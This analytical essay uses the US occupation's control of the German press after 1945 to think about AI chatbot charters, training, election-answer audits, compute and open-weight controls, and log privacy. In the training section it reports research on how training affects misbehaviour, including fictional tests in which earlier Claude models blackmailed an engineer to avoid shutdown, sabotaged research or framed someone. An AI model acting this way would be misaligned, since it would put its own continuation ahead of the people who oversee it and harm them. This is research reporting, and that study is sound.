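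The method depended on readers noticing the difference from the Nazi press, which Germans remembered well. Chatbot users usually see only one system's answer, so they have less to compare it with, and a fluent answer can leave out a great deal without looking incomplete. A chatbot could still set a useful example by showing its sources and saying what the evidence doesn't show, but someone would have to present its answers beside those of other systems for the example to spread.

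His second idea was that popularity with German readers was desirable but not the main test of whether the paper was doing its job, and that it might be necessary "at times to risk unpopularity". The paper could take that risk because the army funded it and it carried no advertising. But an AI company loses income when it loses users, and the flattering version of GPT-4o reached the public in 2025 partly because trial users had liked it. A clause accepting unpopularity would therefore have to apply to the decision to release a model. For example, the company could commit to never letting high user ratings outweigh a failed accuracy test.

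Anthropic's Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's lead authors, makes a similar point in more personal terms. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), she describes saying something that is hard to hear, without harshness, as a way of caring for the person. This is good advice for a single conversation but an incomplete test of the whole system, because a biased or careless chatbot will also annoy people. Managers who stop relying on popularity need another measure.

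### Reporter and spokesman

Eisenhower's reason for risking unpopularity was that the paper was the official newspaper of the American government in Germany and the "spokesman for the American point of view". That reason makes the idea less attractive. He was asking the same editors to be objective and to represent a government, so some of the unpopularity he expected would have come from speaking for Washington rather than from printing facts that readers disliked.

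Labelling eased the conflict. *Die Neue Zeitung* was openly American, so readers could allow for its loyalties, and its editorial page gave the government's views a place outside the news. But editors still had to choose which stories to print, and they could have pursued every item in the ICD's statement of purpose with accurate reports and still given readers a lopsided picture. OMGUS described the paper's mixture of American, German and world news as a "balanced diet", a comparison in which an official decides what is good for the reader. Elmer Davis of the Office of War Information had used a harsher version to defend the ban on Allied newspapers. Time reported that he called Germany a sick man who could "get only what the doctors prescribe".

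Accuracy alone could not settle the quarrel over Churchill's "iron curtain" speech. Habe gave the speech less prominence than officials wanted, but either treatment could have been accurate in every sentence. To settle it, the editors would have needed a rule about selection, such as covering an important speech at the same length whether it helped or embarrassed the government. Eisenhower's published aims contained no such rule.

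An AI company has the same conflict when users ask its chatbot about AI regulation, copyright lawsuits or the company's own safety record. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution tells Claude to give the company's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people, except that Claude should consider the harm its own conduct could do to the company. This reverses Eisenhower's spokesman clause, and a public that depends on a few companies should want every charter to do the same. Outsiders can test whether a model complies.

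### Two current charters

Both companies' charters now rely more on broad values and judgement. According to Axios, Claude's earlier constitution focused on explicit principles and guardrails. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. The new version groups its guidance under faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

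| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | No lies, including white lies; confidence should match the evidence | Be truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of |
| Political balance | Balanced information on contested questions; plain statements where the evidence is clear | Earlier versions: an objective point of view by default, and no hidden agenda |
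| Who may change the text | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Admitted shortfall | Claude's behaviour might not always match the text | Current models do not yet fully reflect the update |

The Anthropic entries on accuracy and balance describe the January 2026 text. The safest reading of OpenAI's revision is that it changed little on political balance. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

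Both companies admit that their models fall short, whereas Eisenhower made no such admission about his paper on its anniversary. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic promises to report these shortfalls in places such as system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. The document covers the company's general-access models, and some specialised models do not fully fit it. OpenAI's admission appears in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's account of a Reuters report. The account adds that OpenAI is exploring new training methods to close the gap.

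OpenAI and Anthropic each control their own text, and either could rewrite its rules on political questions the week before an election without anyone else's consent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Anthropic lets anyone reuse its constitution without permission, but editing a copy does not change Claude.

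Mowshowitz's main new complaint is that many of the examples added to the Spec have obvious answers, so neither the model nor the reader learns from them how to handle hard cases. Instruction No. 1 had the same weakness. A charter that requires a model to be fair about immigration settles little until someone specifies which facts a fair answer must include.

### When the public helped to write a charter

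Companies have tried involving the public in the drafting. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Roughly half of the resulting charter overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic then trained a small experimental model on the public charter. It showed less social bias on a standard test than a model trained on the company's principles, and had similar ability in language and mathematics. The same year, OpenAI paid ten teams $100,000 each to try other ways of consulting the public.

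The effect on products was small. Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, when it released Claude 3 in 2024. In 2025 OpenAI compared its Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people around the world and changed some passages. The companies still decide what these documents say. The January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) thanks outside reviewers and lists several Claude models among its authors, but no public vote decided the text.

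The Americans did not ask Germans what the occupation's newspaper was for, so the German precedent does not show how to involve the public in drafting a charter. Consultation could make a charter more legitimate, particularly on what counts as a fair description of each side, but it would not make the AI model follow the charter.

### How a charter becomes behaviour

A charter has to change a model that has already learned from a mass of unrelated text. At Anthropic, the route from the document to an answer runs roughly as follows:

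1. Staff write the charter and explain the reasons for it.
2. They use an AI model to produce training material from it. Some of this consists of documents about the charter and stories in which an AI behaves well. The rest consists of sample conversations with good answers.
3. The model being trained practises on further requests and learns from a grading system's scores.
4. Staff test the model in situations that were not part of its training.

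In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give a detailed example of the second step. They split the constitution into sections and had Claude write requests from users facing difficult ethical problems, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. Claude reviewed and improved each request, then answered it under instructions to follow the constitution. Before the conversation became training material, Claude reread the whole exchange beside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

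The meaning can change at any of these steps. The sample answers may follow the words of a clause and miss its point, or the grader may give the wrong answers higher scores. Kutasov and colleagues found that the grading model Anthropic used at the time was poor at judging the dilemmas they were studying. Selecting training examples by its scores worked even worse than removing every example in which the AI misbehaved.

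### What the training experiments found

In fictional tests, earlier Claude models sometimes misbehaved in ways such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. To study this behavior, Kutasov and colleagues trained versions of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on different material and measured how often each misbehaved in scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. They counted the training material in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

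| Additional training material | Approximate amount | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of those reasoned examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

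Training the model on examples of good conduct alone improved its behaviour surprisingly little, even when the examples closely resembled the test. To get better examples, the researchers told the AI writing them to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, then removed those instructions before training the model. The new examples explained why the AI was refusing, and misbehaviour fell to about 3 percent.

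The advice conversations gave the most interesting result because they did not resemble the test. In them, a user had the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. They worked as well as about 28 times as much material modelled on the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. When the researchers left out the final rewriting step, misbehaviour rose to 19 percent, nearly as high as with no additional training.

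In a separate set of experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution together with stories of well-behaved AIs. The models' rate of blackmail in a test fell from 65 to 19 percent, although few of the stories resembled the test. The benefit lasted through later training by feedback. Documents also taught the constitution's content better than question-and-answer conversations did. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they believed, so they had not fully taken on the character the documents described.

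These results qualify Eisenhower's faith in teaching by example. At least for these models, examples worked much better when they came with reasons. The results may not apply to German journalists, but the press control officer who went through the previous week's mistakes with his staff was also giving them reasons along with examples.

These results may not apply to politics. Anthropic's staff ran the experiments on the company's own models, mostly small and medium-sized, and warn that other companies may get different results. None of the main tests concerned political answers, and a model that has learned not to blackmail people may still describe one party's tax plan more favorably than the other's.

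Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic about training in general. Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of Anthropic's models, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This summarises experience and lacks the controlled comparisons that Kutasov and colleagues made, but it is more recent and covers more than a few scenarios. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that training directly on test-like cases carried over badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

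It would be prudent to assume that a charter's clause on political fairness has had no effect until a test shows otherwise. The test should be based on the model's answers, because its account of its own reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. Lindsey reports that one of Anthropic's newest models is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

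### Turning Eisenhower's clause into a test

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to set an example of objective reporting, and a user asks whether the state should require voters to show photo identification. The question mixes facts with values. Documented cases of one person voting at a polling station under another's name are very rare, which weakens the case for the requirement. But the economists Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons studied strict identification laws between 2008 and 2018 and found no significant reduction in turnout, which weakens the objection that such laws keep people from voting.

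Eisenhower's clause could become a rule with three parts:

1. Give the established facts that bear on the question, including those the user may not welcome.
2. Give the same facts whichever side the user seems to favour.
3. Where the remaining disagreement is about values, describe the main positions in terms their supporters would accept, and do not choose between them.

To test the rule, a politically mixed panel would agree on a short list of facts that a good answer should include. Testers would then put the question to the chatbot in 300 separate conversations. The user would express no view in 100 of these, mention supporting the requirement in another 100, and mention opposing it in the remaining 100. Graders who did not know what view the user had expressed would record which of the facts each answer contained and any errors or loaded descriptions. User ratings would not count, in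 keeping with Eisenhower's view of popularity.

If 92 of the 100 answers to opponents of the requirement mentioned that impersonation is rare, but only 61 of the 100 answers to supporters did, the gap would be 31 percentage points. The margin of error is about 11 points, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Even if every sentence in all 200 answers were true, the chatbot would have failed the second part of the rule, because it more often withheld an unwelcome fact from the people least likely to know it. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this, just as a fact-checker would have missed the dispute over Churchill's speech.

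One question is too few to judge a whole system. With 200 questions and six facts for each, testers would have 1,200 gaps to examine, and about 60 would look significant by chance. Testers should therefore pass or fail the company on the average gap between welcome and unwelcome facts, using a limit fixed in advance, and use individual gaps to decide where to look more closely.

The questions should also resemble what people ask. The September analysis of 250,000 Claude conversations, published in Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), found that about 5.75 percent of the American ones touched on politics, public policy or social issues, roughly eleven times the share about elections or voting. People used Claude to follow the news, research policy and find out where candidates stood. A test limited to requests for voting advice would leave out nearly all of this. The test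 should also include questions about the company and its competitors, to check whether the chatbot's answers favor the company.

The panel should keep half the questions secret. If a company trains its model on the published half, scores on those questions will probably rise even if the model has become no fairer. An equal rise on the secret half would suggest that the model had learned more than how to answer the published questions.

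The company would still have to act on a failure, and a charter that describes how it wants its models to behave does not commit it to any specific action. It could instead promise to publish each new model's results before release, along with the charter version, the date and the name of the person who approved the model. A regulator could check that notice as easily as an American officer could check a party handbill, without deciding who is right about voter identification.

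## Rationing supply and checking what is published

The ICD could enforce its rules because it procured the newsprint for the licensed press and its press control officers read what the editors printed. Both controls relied on the newspaper being a physical object. Each issue used up paper, so publishers kept needing more, and every copy was the same, so an officer could check an issue by reading one copy. AI answers differ in both respects, because anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can use it indefinitely, and a chatbot writes a separate reply for each user.

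### Paper as a means of control

Newsprint was scarce in the American zone, as were coal, petrol, zinc, lead and machinery. According to OMGUS's bulletin of 26 January 1946, 100 kilograms of newsprint cost 27 Reichsmarks through the ICD and 35 to 50 on the black market. A publisher without a licence would have paid 30 to 85 percent more, which a prosperous one could have afforded. The bigger obstacle was that printers could lawfully work only for licensed publishers. OMGUS feared that if publishers bought their own paper, demand would exceed supply and feed the black market, and OMGUS would no longer be able to match production to the raw materials available.

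One persistent applicant told a press control officer that his family had published the local newspaper for 90 years, that two freight cars of paper had reached him the day before, and that he could get enough to last a year. Officers who investigated such claims usually found them to be wishful thinking, but this one was possible. If a freight car carried 15 tonnes and a four-page newspaper weighed 15 grams, the two cars held enough paper for 2 million copies, or a year of a twice-weekly newspaper that sold about 19,000 copies an issue. Eventually, though, he would have had to find more. A newspaper that lost its licence would also stop appearing when its paper ran out, even if nobody came to close it.

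The ICD limited circulation to one newspaper for every five people. OMGUS put the zone's population at more than 16 million in November 1946, so the ratio allowed about 3.2 million copies. Combined circulation at the end of that year was more than five million. About 1.5 million of those copies were *Die Neue Zeitung*, which leaves a little over 3.5 million for the licensed press, so the ICD seems to have kept fairly close to its ratio. The limit made a licence valuable because a newspaper could sell nearly everything it printed, and no rival could start up and print more.

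It also gave power to whoever divided up the copies. Distributors tended to ignore villages that would receive only a few, and press control officers had to make sure the newspapers got there. In one case, about a month after the ICD licensed the *Schwäbische Donau-Zeitung* in Ulm, the distributor in Göppingen wrote that the local military government had limited the paper to 4,000 copies there. Investigators traced the order to a woman who claimed to be the local press control officer. She readily admitted restricting both the Ulm paper and the *Stuttgarter Zeitung* to protect the town's chances of getting its own newspaper. Her order didn't mention content, and readers would have noticed only that the newspaper had sold out.

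### What AI companies need to reach the public

Computing power is the closest counterpart to newsprint, because AI systems need it for every answer. A few companies design the best chips and a few more rent them out, so a government could tell them whom to supply. But hospitals, banks and games use the same chips, and answering questions about politics takes only a small part of the chips' capacity. A government could cut off a chatbot this way if it had millions of users and ran in a known data centre, but this would be much harder if the chatbot ran on a few machines.

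Access to a model is easier to withdraw. Many apps rent a model from the company that made it, and that company can refuse to serve them. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models with less than a week's notice, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic could act faster than the ICD, but it was a private company restricting a customer that a competitor might soon own.

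App stores are a weaker point of control. In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its chatbot app in South Korea after the country's privacy regulator objected to its handling of personal data. People who already had the app could still use it, the website still worked, and downloads resumed in April.

Default placement may matter most, because it directs people's attention, which remains scarce even when text is easy to produce. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, although users could change the setting in a minute. A chatbot built into a phone or search page has the same kind of advantage as a licensed newspaper that was the only one in its town. Whoever awards that placement can favour one product without forbidding any other, as the woman in Göppingen tried to do for her town's future newspaper.

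An American government that rationed these supplies to control political answers would probably lose in court. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, because it singled out the press and an exemption left only a few large newspapers paying it. The Court did not require proof that the state intended to censor anyone. Rules on fair access to app stores and default settings would be much safer legally if they applied to every kind of software.

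### Open-weight models and the companies that run them

Open-weight models can't be rationed as newsprint was, because the supply of copies doesn't run out. In a November 2026 report on American firms' use of Chinese models, the Republican chairmen of two congressional committees warn that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Each product keeps the original model's training but need not disclose where the model came from. Anyone can also remove a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

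A regulator would have trouble even counting such models, as two of the companies the committees investigated illustrate. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid or signed a contract with a Chinese developer, so a regulator would have learned almost nothing about this use from sales figures.

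The families also have many derivatives. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen by March 2026. If the site removed them all, copies already downloaded would keep working.

The chairmen's report is a political document meant to persuade Congress to fund American alternatives, but its facts about Airbnb and DoorDash came from the companies, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate their dependence. Its company examples concern customer service and coding rather than news, though a chatbot that answered questions about elections could use the same models in the same way.

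Suppliers do keep some power over future models. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Users who lost access would fall behind gradually as their models aged. They would also need time to change supplier, whereas a newspaper could print on any paper it was given. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months.

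Regulating the company that offers a model to the public would be more practical. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists an AI bill of materials among the report's 12 recommendations. This list of the models inside a product resembles the printer's name that the occupiers required on party handbills. Alibaba may not be able to see that Airbnb uses its model, but regulators can find Airbnb, which knows which model it is using and controls the servers where it could record the answers.

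That would leave out people who run a model privately, which is probably right in most cases. A model that answers only its owner is more like the mail and the telephone, which SHAEF's manual did not cover. It would also leave out a foreign propagandist who uses an open-weight model to write thousands of posts. The social network that carries the posts would be more likely to notice them than anyone looking for the model.

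### How quickly a cost barrier disappears

Some controls work only if large companies alone can afford the most capable systems, but prices are falling too fast for that to last. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Roodman and Bye of the research group Epoch AI tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

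At that rate, a task that costs $10 million today will cost about $59,000 in two years ($10 million divided by 13 × 13). A government or a big company could pay today's price, but a local campaign group could pay the later one. A law that applied only to operators who spent more than $1 million on a task would by then not cover an operator who paid about $5,900 for what costs $1 million today.

The result depends heavily on the rate, which varied with the subject and with how long AI had been able to reach the score.

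| Rate used | Yearly fall | Cost of the $10 million task after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five benchmarks | 13-fold | $59,000 |
| Slowest rate for game-based puzzles | 7-fold | $204,000 |
| Fastest rate for mathematics | 19-fold | $28,000 |
| Rate for a score that AI first reached two years ago | 4.7-fold | $453,000 |

Prices fell fastest, by 75-fold a year, just after AI first reached a given score, so a newly possible task would probably become affordable sooner than it would at the average rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites two other estimates, 24.5-fold a year for a mathematics benchmark and only 3.23-fold for a harder one. At the lowest rate, the $10 million task would still cost nearly $1 million after two years.

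These calculations assume that the trend continues, that the task behaves like a benchmark, and that nearly all of the cost comes from running a model. They exclude the cost of training a new model and of the staff and advertising needed to reach an audience. Staff and advertising don't become 13 times cheaper each year, so cheap AI would reduce the cost of producing propaganda by much more than the cost of getting people to read it.

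Open-weight models also follow the leaders closely. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. In some fields the delay may be shorter. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's report that in September 2026 an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu was about as good at building cyberattacks as Mythos Preview, which had been judged too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, but it seems unlikely to have invented a finding that makes its rival's product look good. If those delays are typical, restricting a capability at its source would gain a government between a few months and a year.

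Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models may threaten the leading closed models less than it seems, because the closed models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. If so, most people will stay with a few large companies. That would be bad for competition, but it would let an inspector check most of the answers the public receives by visiting a handful of offices.

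### From approval before printing to review afterwards

At first the ICD approved newspaper copy before it was printed. In August 1945 it began to review newspapers after publication instead. This made editors responsible for what they printed, since they could no longer point to an officer's approval. It also let them publish the news on time. Editors still weren't free, because the ICD could withdraw their licences.

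OMGUS's January bulletin called for "constant scrutiny" of content, editorial trend and the treatment of news. Officers met the licensees regularly to go over the paper and agree on changes. They also had to follow local events themselves to notice what the paper left out, because editors who had just emerged from twelve years of suppression tended to fill their pages with opinion and neglect local news.

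Officers also wrote reports on what the newspapers printed. Officials could use these reports to correct bad journalism, but also to build a case against an editor. The reports on the *Frankfurter Rundschau* from early 1947 illustrate this risk, because Emil Carlebach, one of its editors, lost his licence that August, probably for his politics.

The Americans made a similar change in price control. At first, German price offices had to submit orders to the military government 15 days before the orders took effect. From November 1945 the orders took effect as soon as the Americans received copies, and OMGUS could cancel them afterwards. A year later it had used this power only a few times. In both cases the Americans gave up advance approval within months, though they had the legal authority to keep it.

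Officers could review the press after publication because there was so little of it. If each of the 44 licensed newspapers at the end of 1946 printed three six-page issues a week, officers had about 800 pages a week to read. Reading just one answer for each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users would take 500,000 people, each reading one answer a minute for 40 hours.

Companies already use software to block some dangerous answers before users see them, but somebody has to check the software. A government can also approve a whole service in advance. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026), China's internet regulator must approve every generative AI service available in the country, and no leading American model has its approval. This resembles licensing a newspaper more than approving each issue, because approval comes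 before the service has written most of its answers.

A service can also change after approval. CyberScoop describes an audit of answers to voters' questions. Between two rounds of testing in February 2026, Google's AI switched from written summaries to links, at least for people browsing in private mode. The change may well have been an improvement, but an inspector who had approved the summaries would have had to start again. Review after publication is therefore the better model for AI, as long as it is continuous.

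### What recent audits have measured

*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, is the broadest audit of AI assistants' answers about the news. Journalists from 22 public-service media organisations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on criteria such as accuracy, sourcing and context. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, a serious sourcing problem in 31 percent and a major accuracy problem in 20 percent. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, far more than the other assistants.

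The journalists knew their own stories well, so they were good judges of whether an answer had misreported one. But their employers compete with chatbots for audiences, and the headline figure counted missing or misleading sources as well as false claims. The 20 percent figure is a better measure of how often an answer was substantially wrong. The companies have since replaced the models.

The definition of a fault can change the result even more. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports a study in which the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90 percent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. A regulator who used the broader measure would fault almost every answer and have trouble telling a dangerous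 chatbot from an ordinary one.

The largest test before the 2026 midterm elections covered seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two kinds of AI search. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that by late October the researchers had analysed 151,872 answers to common voter questions across 63 races for Congress and governor. They found wrong and outdated information about voting and candidates, substantial differences between products, and significant gaps between answers in English and Spanish.

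If the researchers spread the answers evenly, they had about 340 for each product in each race, enough to compare products but not to find rare errors in a single district. The answers contained 1,571,181 citations, about ten each. Checking whether those sources support an answer takes longer than checking the answer against an official voting date, but it matters. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a study commissioned by the *New York Times* in which 37 to 56 percent of Google's AI search summaries, depending on the model, contained claims that their sources did not support. The study used general questions, so the rate for election questions may differ.

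Inspectors also have to choose which questions to ask. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested 400 prompts on each of six models. The audit, published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tailored its prompts to ten states, chosen partly because they had changed their election rules, faced lawsuits or had a history of disputes. This is a sensible way to look for errors, much as the ICD might have started with a newspaper that had drawn complaints. But the error rate in such states is weak evidence of the average voter's chance of getting a bad answer.

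The difficulty of the questions can also favour the chatbots. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and the rating company NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots handled them surprisingly well, though some AI search summaries did worse. A year before that test, NewsGuard found false claims in 35 percent of answers from ten leading chatbots, up from 18 percent in August 2024, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026).

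NewsGuard found that chatbots declined to answer 31 percent of its questions in 2024 and none in 2025, so part of the increase in errors probably came from chatbots answering questions they had once refused. That could have happened even if the models' information was no less accurate in 2025. An audit should report refusals as well as errors, because otherwise a chatbot that refused every question could get a perfect score.

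AI products change, so a single audit soon goes out of date. Before the 2024 presidential election, MIT researchers asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost every day (Kulp, 2025). They collected more than 16 million answers between July and November and found that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted over time, which a single test could not have shown. This method is the closest equivalent to a press control officer reading every issue, and the researchers did not need the companies' logs because they only had to ask questions.

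### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose an inspector checks 300 randomly chosen answers and finds no faults. If 1 percent of all answers were faulty, the chance of drawing 300 good ones in a row would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the inspector can't rule out a fault rate just under 1 percent. If 1.2 billion people each received one answer, a rate that high would mean nearly 12 million faulty answers.

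| Random answers checked, none faulty | Highest rate still consistent with the result | Possible bad answers among 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% | 12 million |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1.2 million |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 120,000 |
| 300,000 | about 0.001% | 12,000 |

A larger sample helps, but checking ten times as many answers only cuts the possible number of bad ones to a tenth. Checkers also miss some faults. If they catch only 80 percent, 300 apparently clean answers are consistent with a true rate of about 1.25 percent, or 15 million bad answers. An officer checking a newspaper did not have to rely on a sample, because every buyer of an issue would read the same text he had read.

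A fault that affects only a few people is even easier to miss. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that researchers are studying how chatbots answer different voters, though they think it is too early for firm conclusions about bias. CyberScoop warns that a chatbot may also adapt its answer to a user's earlier conversations. If a fault affected one user in a thousand, a random sample of 300 users would have only a 26 percent chance of including anyone affected.

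Inspectors should therefore sample each group separately. Instead of drawing 300 answers from all users, they could draw 300 given to Spanish speakers, 300 given to people in a particular state and 300 given to people who have told the chatbot their politics. This is similar to making sure that the newspaper reached the villages. Inspectors would have to choose the groups in advance, and could still miss a fault in a group nobody had thought of.

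The arithmetic also assumes that the answers are a random sample of what the public receives. None of the audits described above used such a sample, because the researchers wrote the questions themselves. A test like theirs can show that a chatbot gets Arizona's voter registration deadline wrong, but finding out how many people in Arizona asked about it requires sampling real conversations.

### Logs and the privacy of readers

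So that an inspector can investigate an answer later, the log should record its text, the model version, the company's instructions to the model, any web pages the model read and the time. The log may also need to include the earlier conversation, because a reply that looks misleading on its own may have been a correct response to what the user had just said. The user's name and account are seldom necessary.

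The ICD could inspect the press without recording who read which article. Its files on the *Frankfurter Rundschau* concerned articles that anyone could buy. But a chatbot's log contains the user's questions, and people ask about illnesses, debts and affairs as well as politics. Users who expect an official to read their conversations may stop asking about politics.

Courts have already ruled on demands for these records. In May 2025 a judge in the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted. The order to keep new conversations ended that September. In November the judge told the company to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and another judge upheld the decision in January 2026.

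Removing names may not keep people anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with numbers in place of their names. Reporters at the *New York Times* soon identified one of them, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from the places and surnames she had searched for. A long conversation with a chatbot usually reveals more about a person than a list of searches.

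A random sample also has to be large if inspectors care only about politics. At the 0.51 percent share that Anthropic found for elections and voting, they would need to search about 59,000 conversations to collect 300 relevant ones. Software could do the search on the company's own computers and show people only the 300, but it would still process the contents of the other 58,700.

The company could keep full logs for, say, 30 days and let an outside inspector choose the sample, so the company could not pick flattering examples. Its software would remove names, addresses and other personal details before the inspector read anything. The inspector would work on the company's premises, take away only totals and a few approved examples, and have no power to request a named person's conversations. A court could let the inspector keep particular records longer if they suggested a serious fault.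 Deleting the other logs this soon would make slow-moving problems harder to trace, but it would avoid building a permanent archive of what people asked.

Users could supply some of the evidence. A German who thought a newspaper had lied could cut out the article and show it to someone, but a screenshot of a chatbot's answer is easy to fake. A company could attach a digital signature to every answer, along with the date and model version, without keeping a copy of the conversation. A voter who received the wrong polling date could then send the signed answer to a regulator, who would know it was genuine. People complain only about errors they notice, so inspectors would still need the random sample to find the ones users had believed.

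## Keeping the new media out of government hands

The ICD built its system of guidance, inspection and directly run stations to remove Nazi influence from German media. In January 1947 it began using the system against communism, largely without telling the Germans. Anyone who sets up a system to repair public information after a capability shock should expect a later government to find another use for it. The Americans saw this danger clearly in the case of a German government, and they designed the zone's radio stations to withstand it.

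### The covert campaign of 1947

The ICD steered the media through "guidances". It used some to tell editors how to treat a coming event or a story from another occupying power, and others to supply propaganda to run as news. In a cable to Washington on 18 January 1947, General Clay set out how far such guidance could go. *The Role of Media in Democratizing Germany* dates the start of the covert campaign to that month.

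| Medium | Who ran it | How the ICD passed on guidance |
|---|---|---|
| *Die Neue Zeitung* | The Americans | In full |
| German radio stations in the zone | German staff under direct ICD control | In full |
| DENA, the news agency | A cooperative of newspaper licensees | "By suggestion" |
| Licensed newspapers | German licensees | "By indirect means" |

The last two channels overlapped because the licensed newspapers took much of their copy from DENA. A suggestion to the agency could affect what dozens of newspapers printed without any of their editors receiving an order.

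In a cable of 1 March, Clay's headquarters explained that it sent the licensed press no guidance because it would be unwise to announce a hands-off policy and then "build up file of guidances in German hands". The Americans were worried about leaving written evidence of interference, as well as about the principle. That worry still gave the newspapers some protection, since officers could not give an editor detailed orders they were unwilling to write down.

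Historians disagree about when the campaign began. Harold Hurwitz, who wrote a history of American press policy in Germany, does not recognise a covert campaign starting in January 1947, and many of the people Hartenian interviewed remembered no single turning point. But Clay's account supports Hartenian. When the army worried in October 1947 that he had announced a major new policy, Clay replied that his instructions only stated directly "what we have done indirectly for many months".

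The ICD saw the campaign as a response to Soviet behaviour. Soviet-run newspapers had sharply increased their attacks on American policy in late 1946, and Hartenian accepts that the Soviet authorities used their media for propaganda. A 1948 congressional report, quoted in *The American Forces Network in the Cold War* (1988), complained of a "stream of misstatements" from Soviet-controlled press and radio. *Das freie Wort?*, a dissertation on the East and West German press, also calls the American use of media in these years "reactive and defensive".

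The provocation was real and deserved an answer, but the Americans did not need to answer it in secret. They had their own newspaper and had reserved time for official programmes on every German station in the zone, so they could have replied openly from the start. After a capability shock, foreign AI propaganda might be just as real, and a government could use it to justify secret instructions to domestic companies.

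Field Horine, the American who ran Radio Munich, resigned over the new policy along with two colleagues because they did not accept that re-educating Germans required a campaign against communism. Herbert Gessner, a Munich commentator, left at about the same time for a station in the Soviet zone, though Hartenian thinks he was angrier about sham denazification in Bavaria. Like Habe at *Die Neue Zeitung* a year earlier, they could refuse to take part in the policy but not stop it. Their departure probably made it easier to carry out, because the stations lost the people most likely to object.

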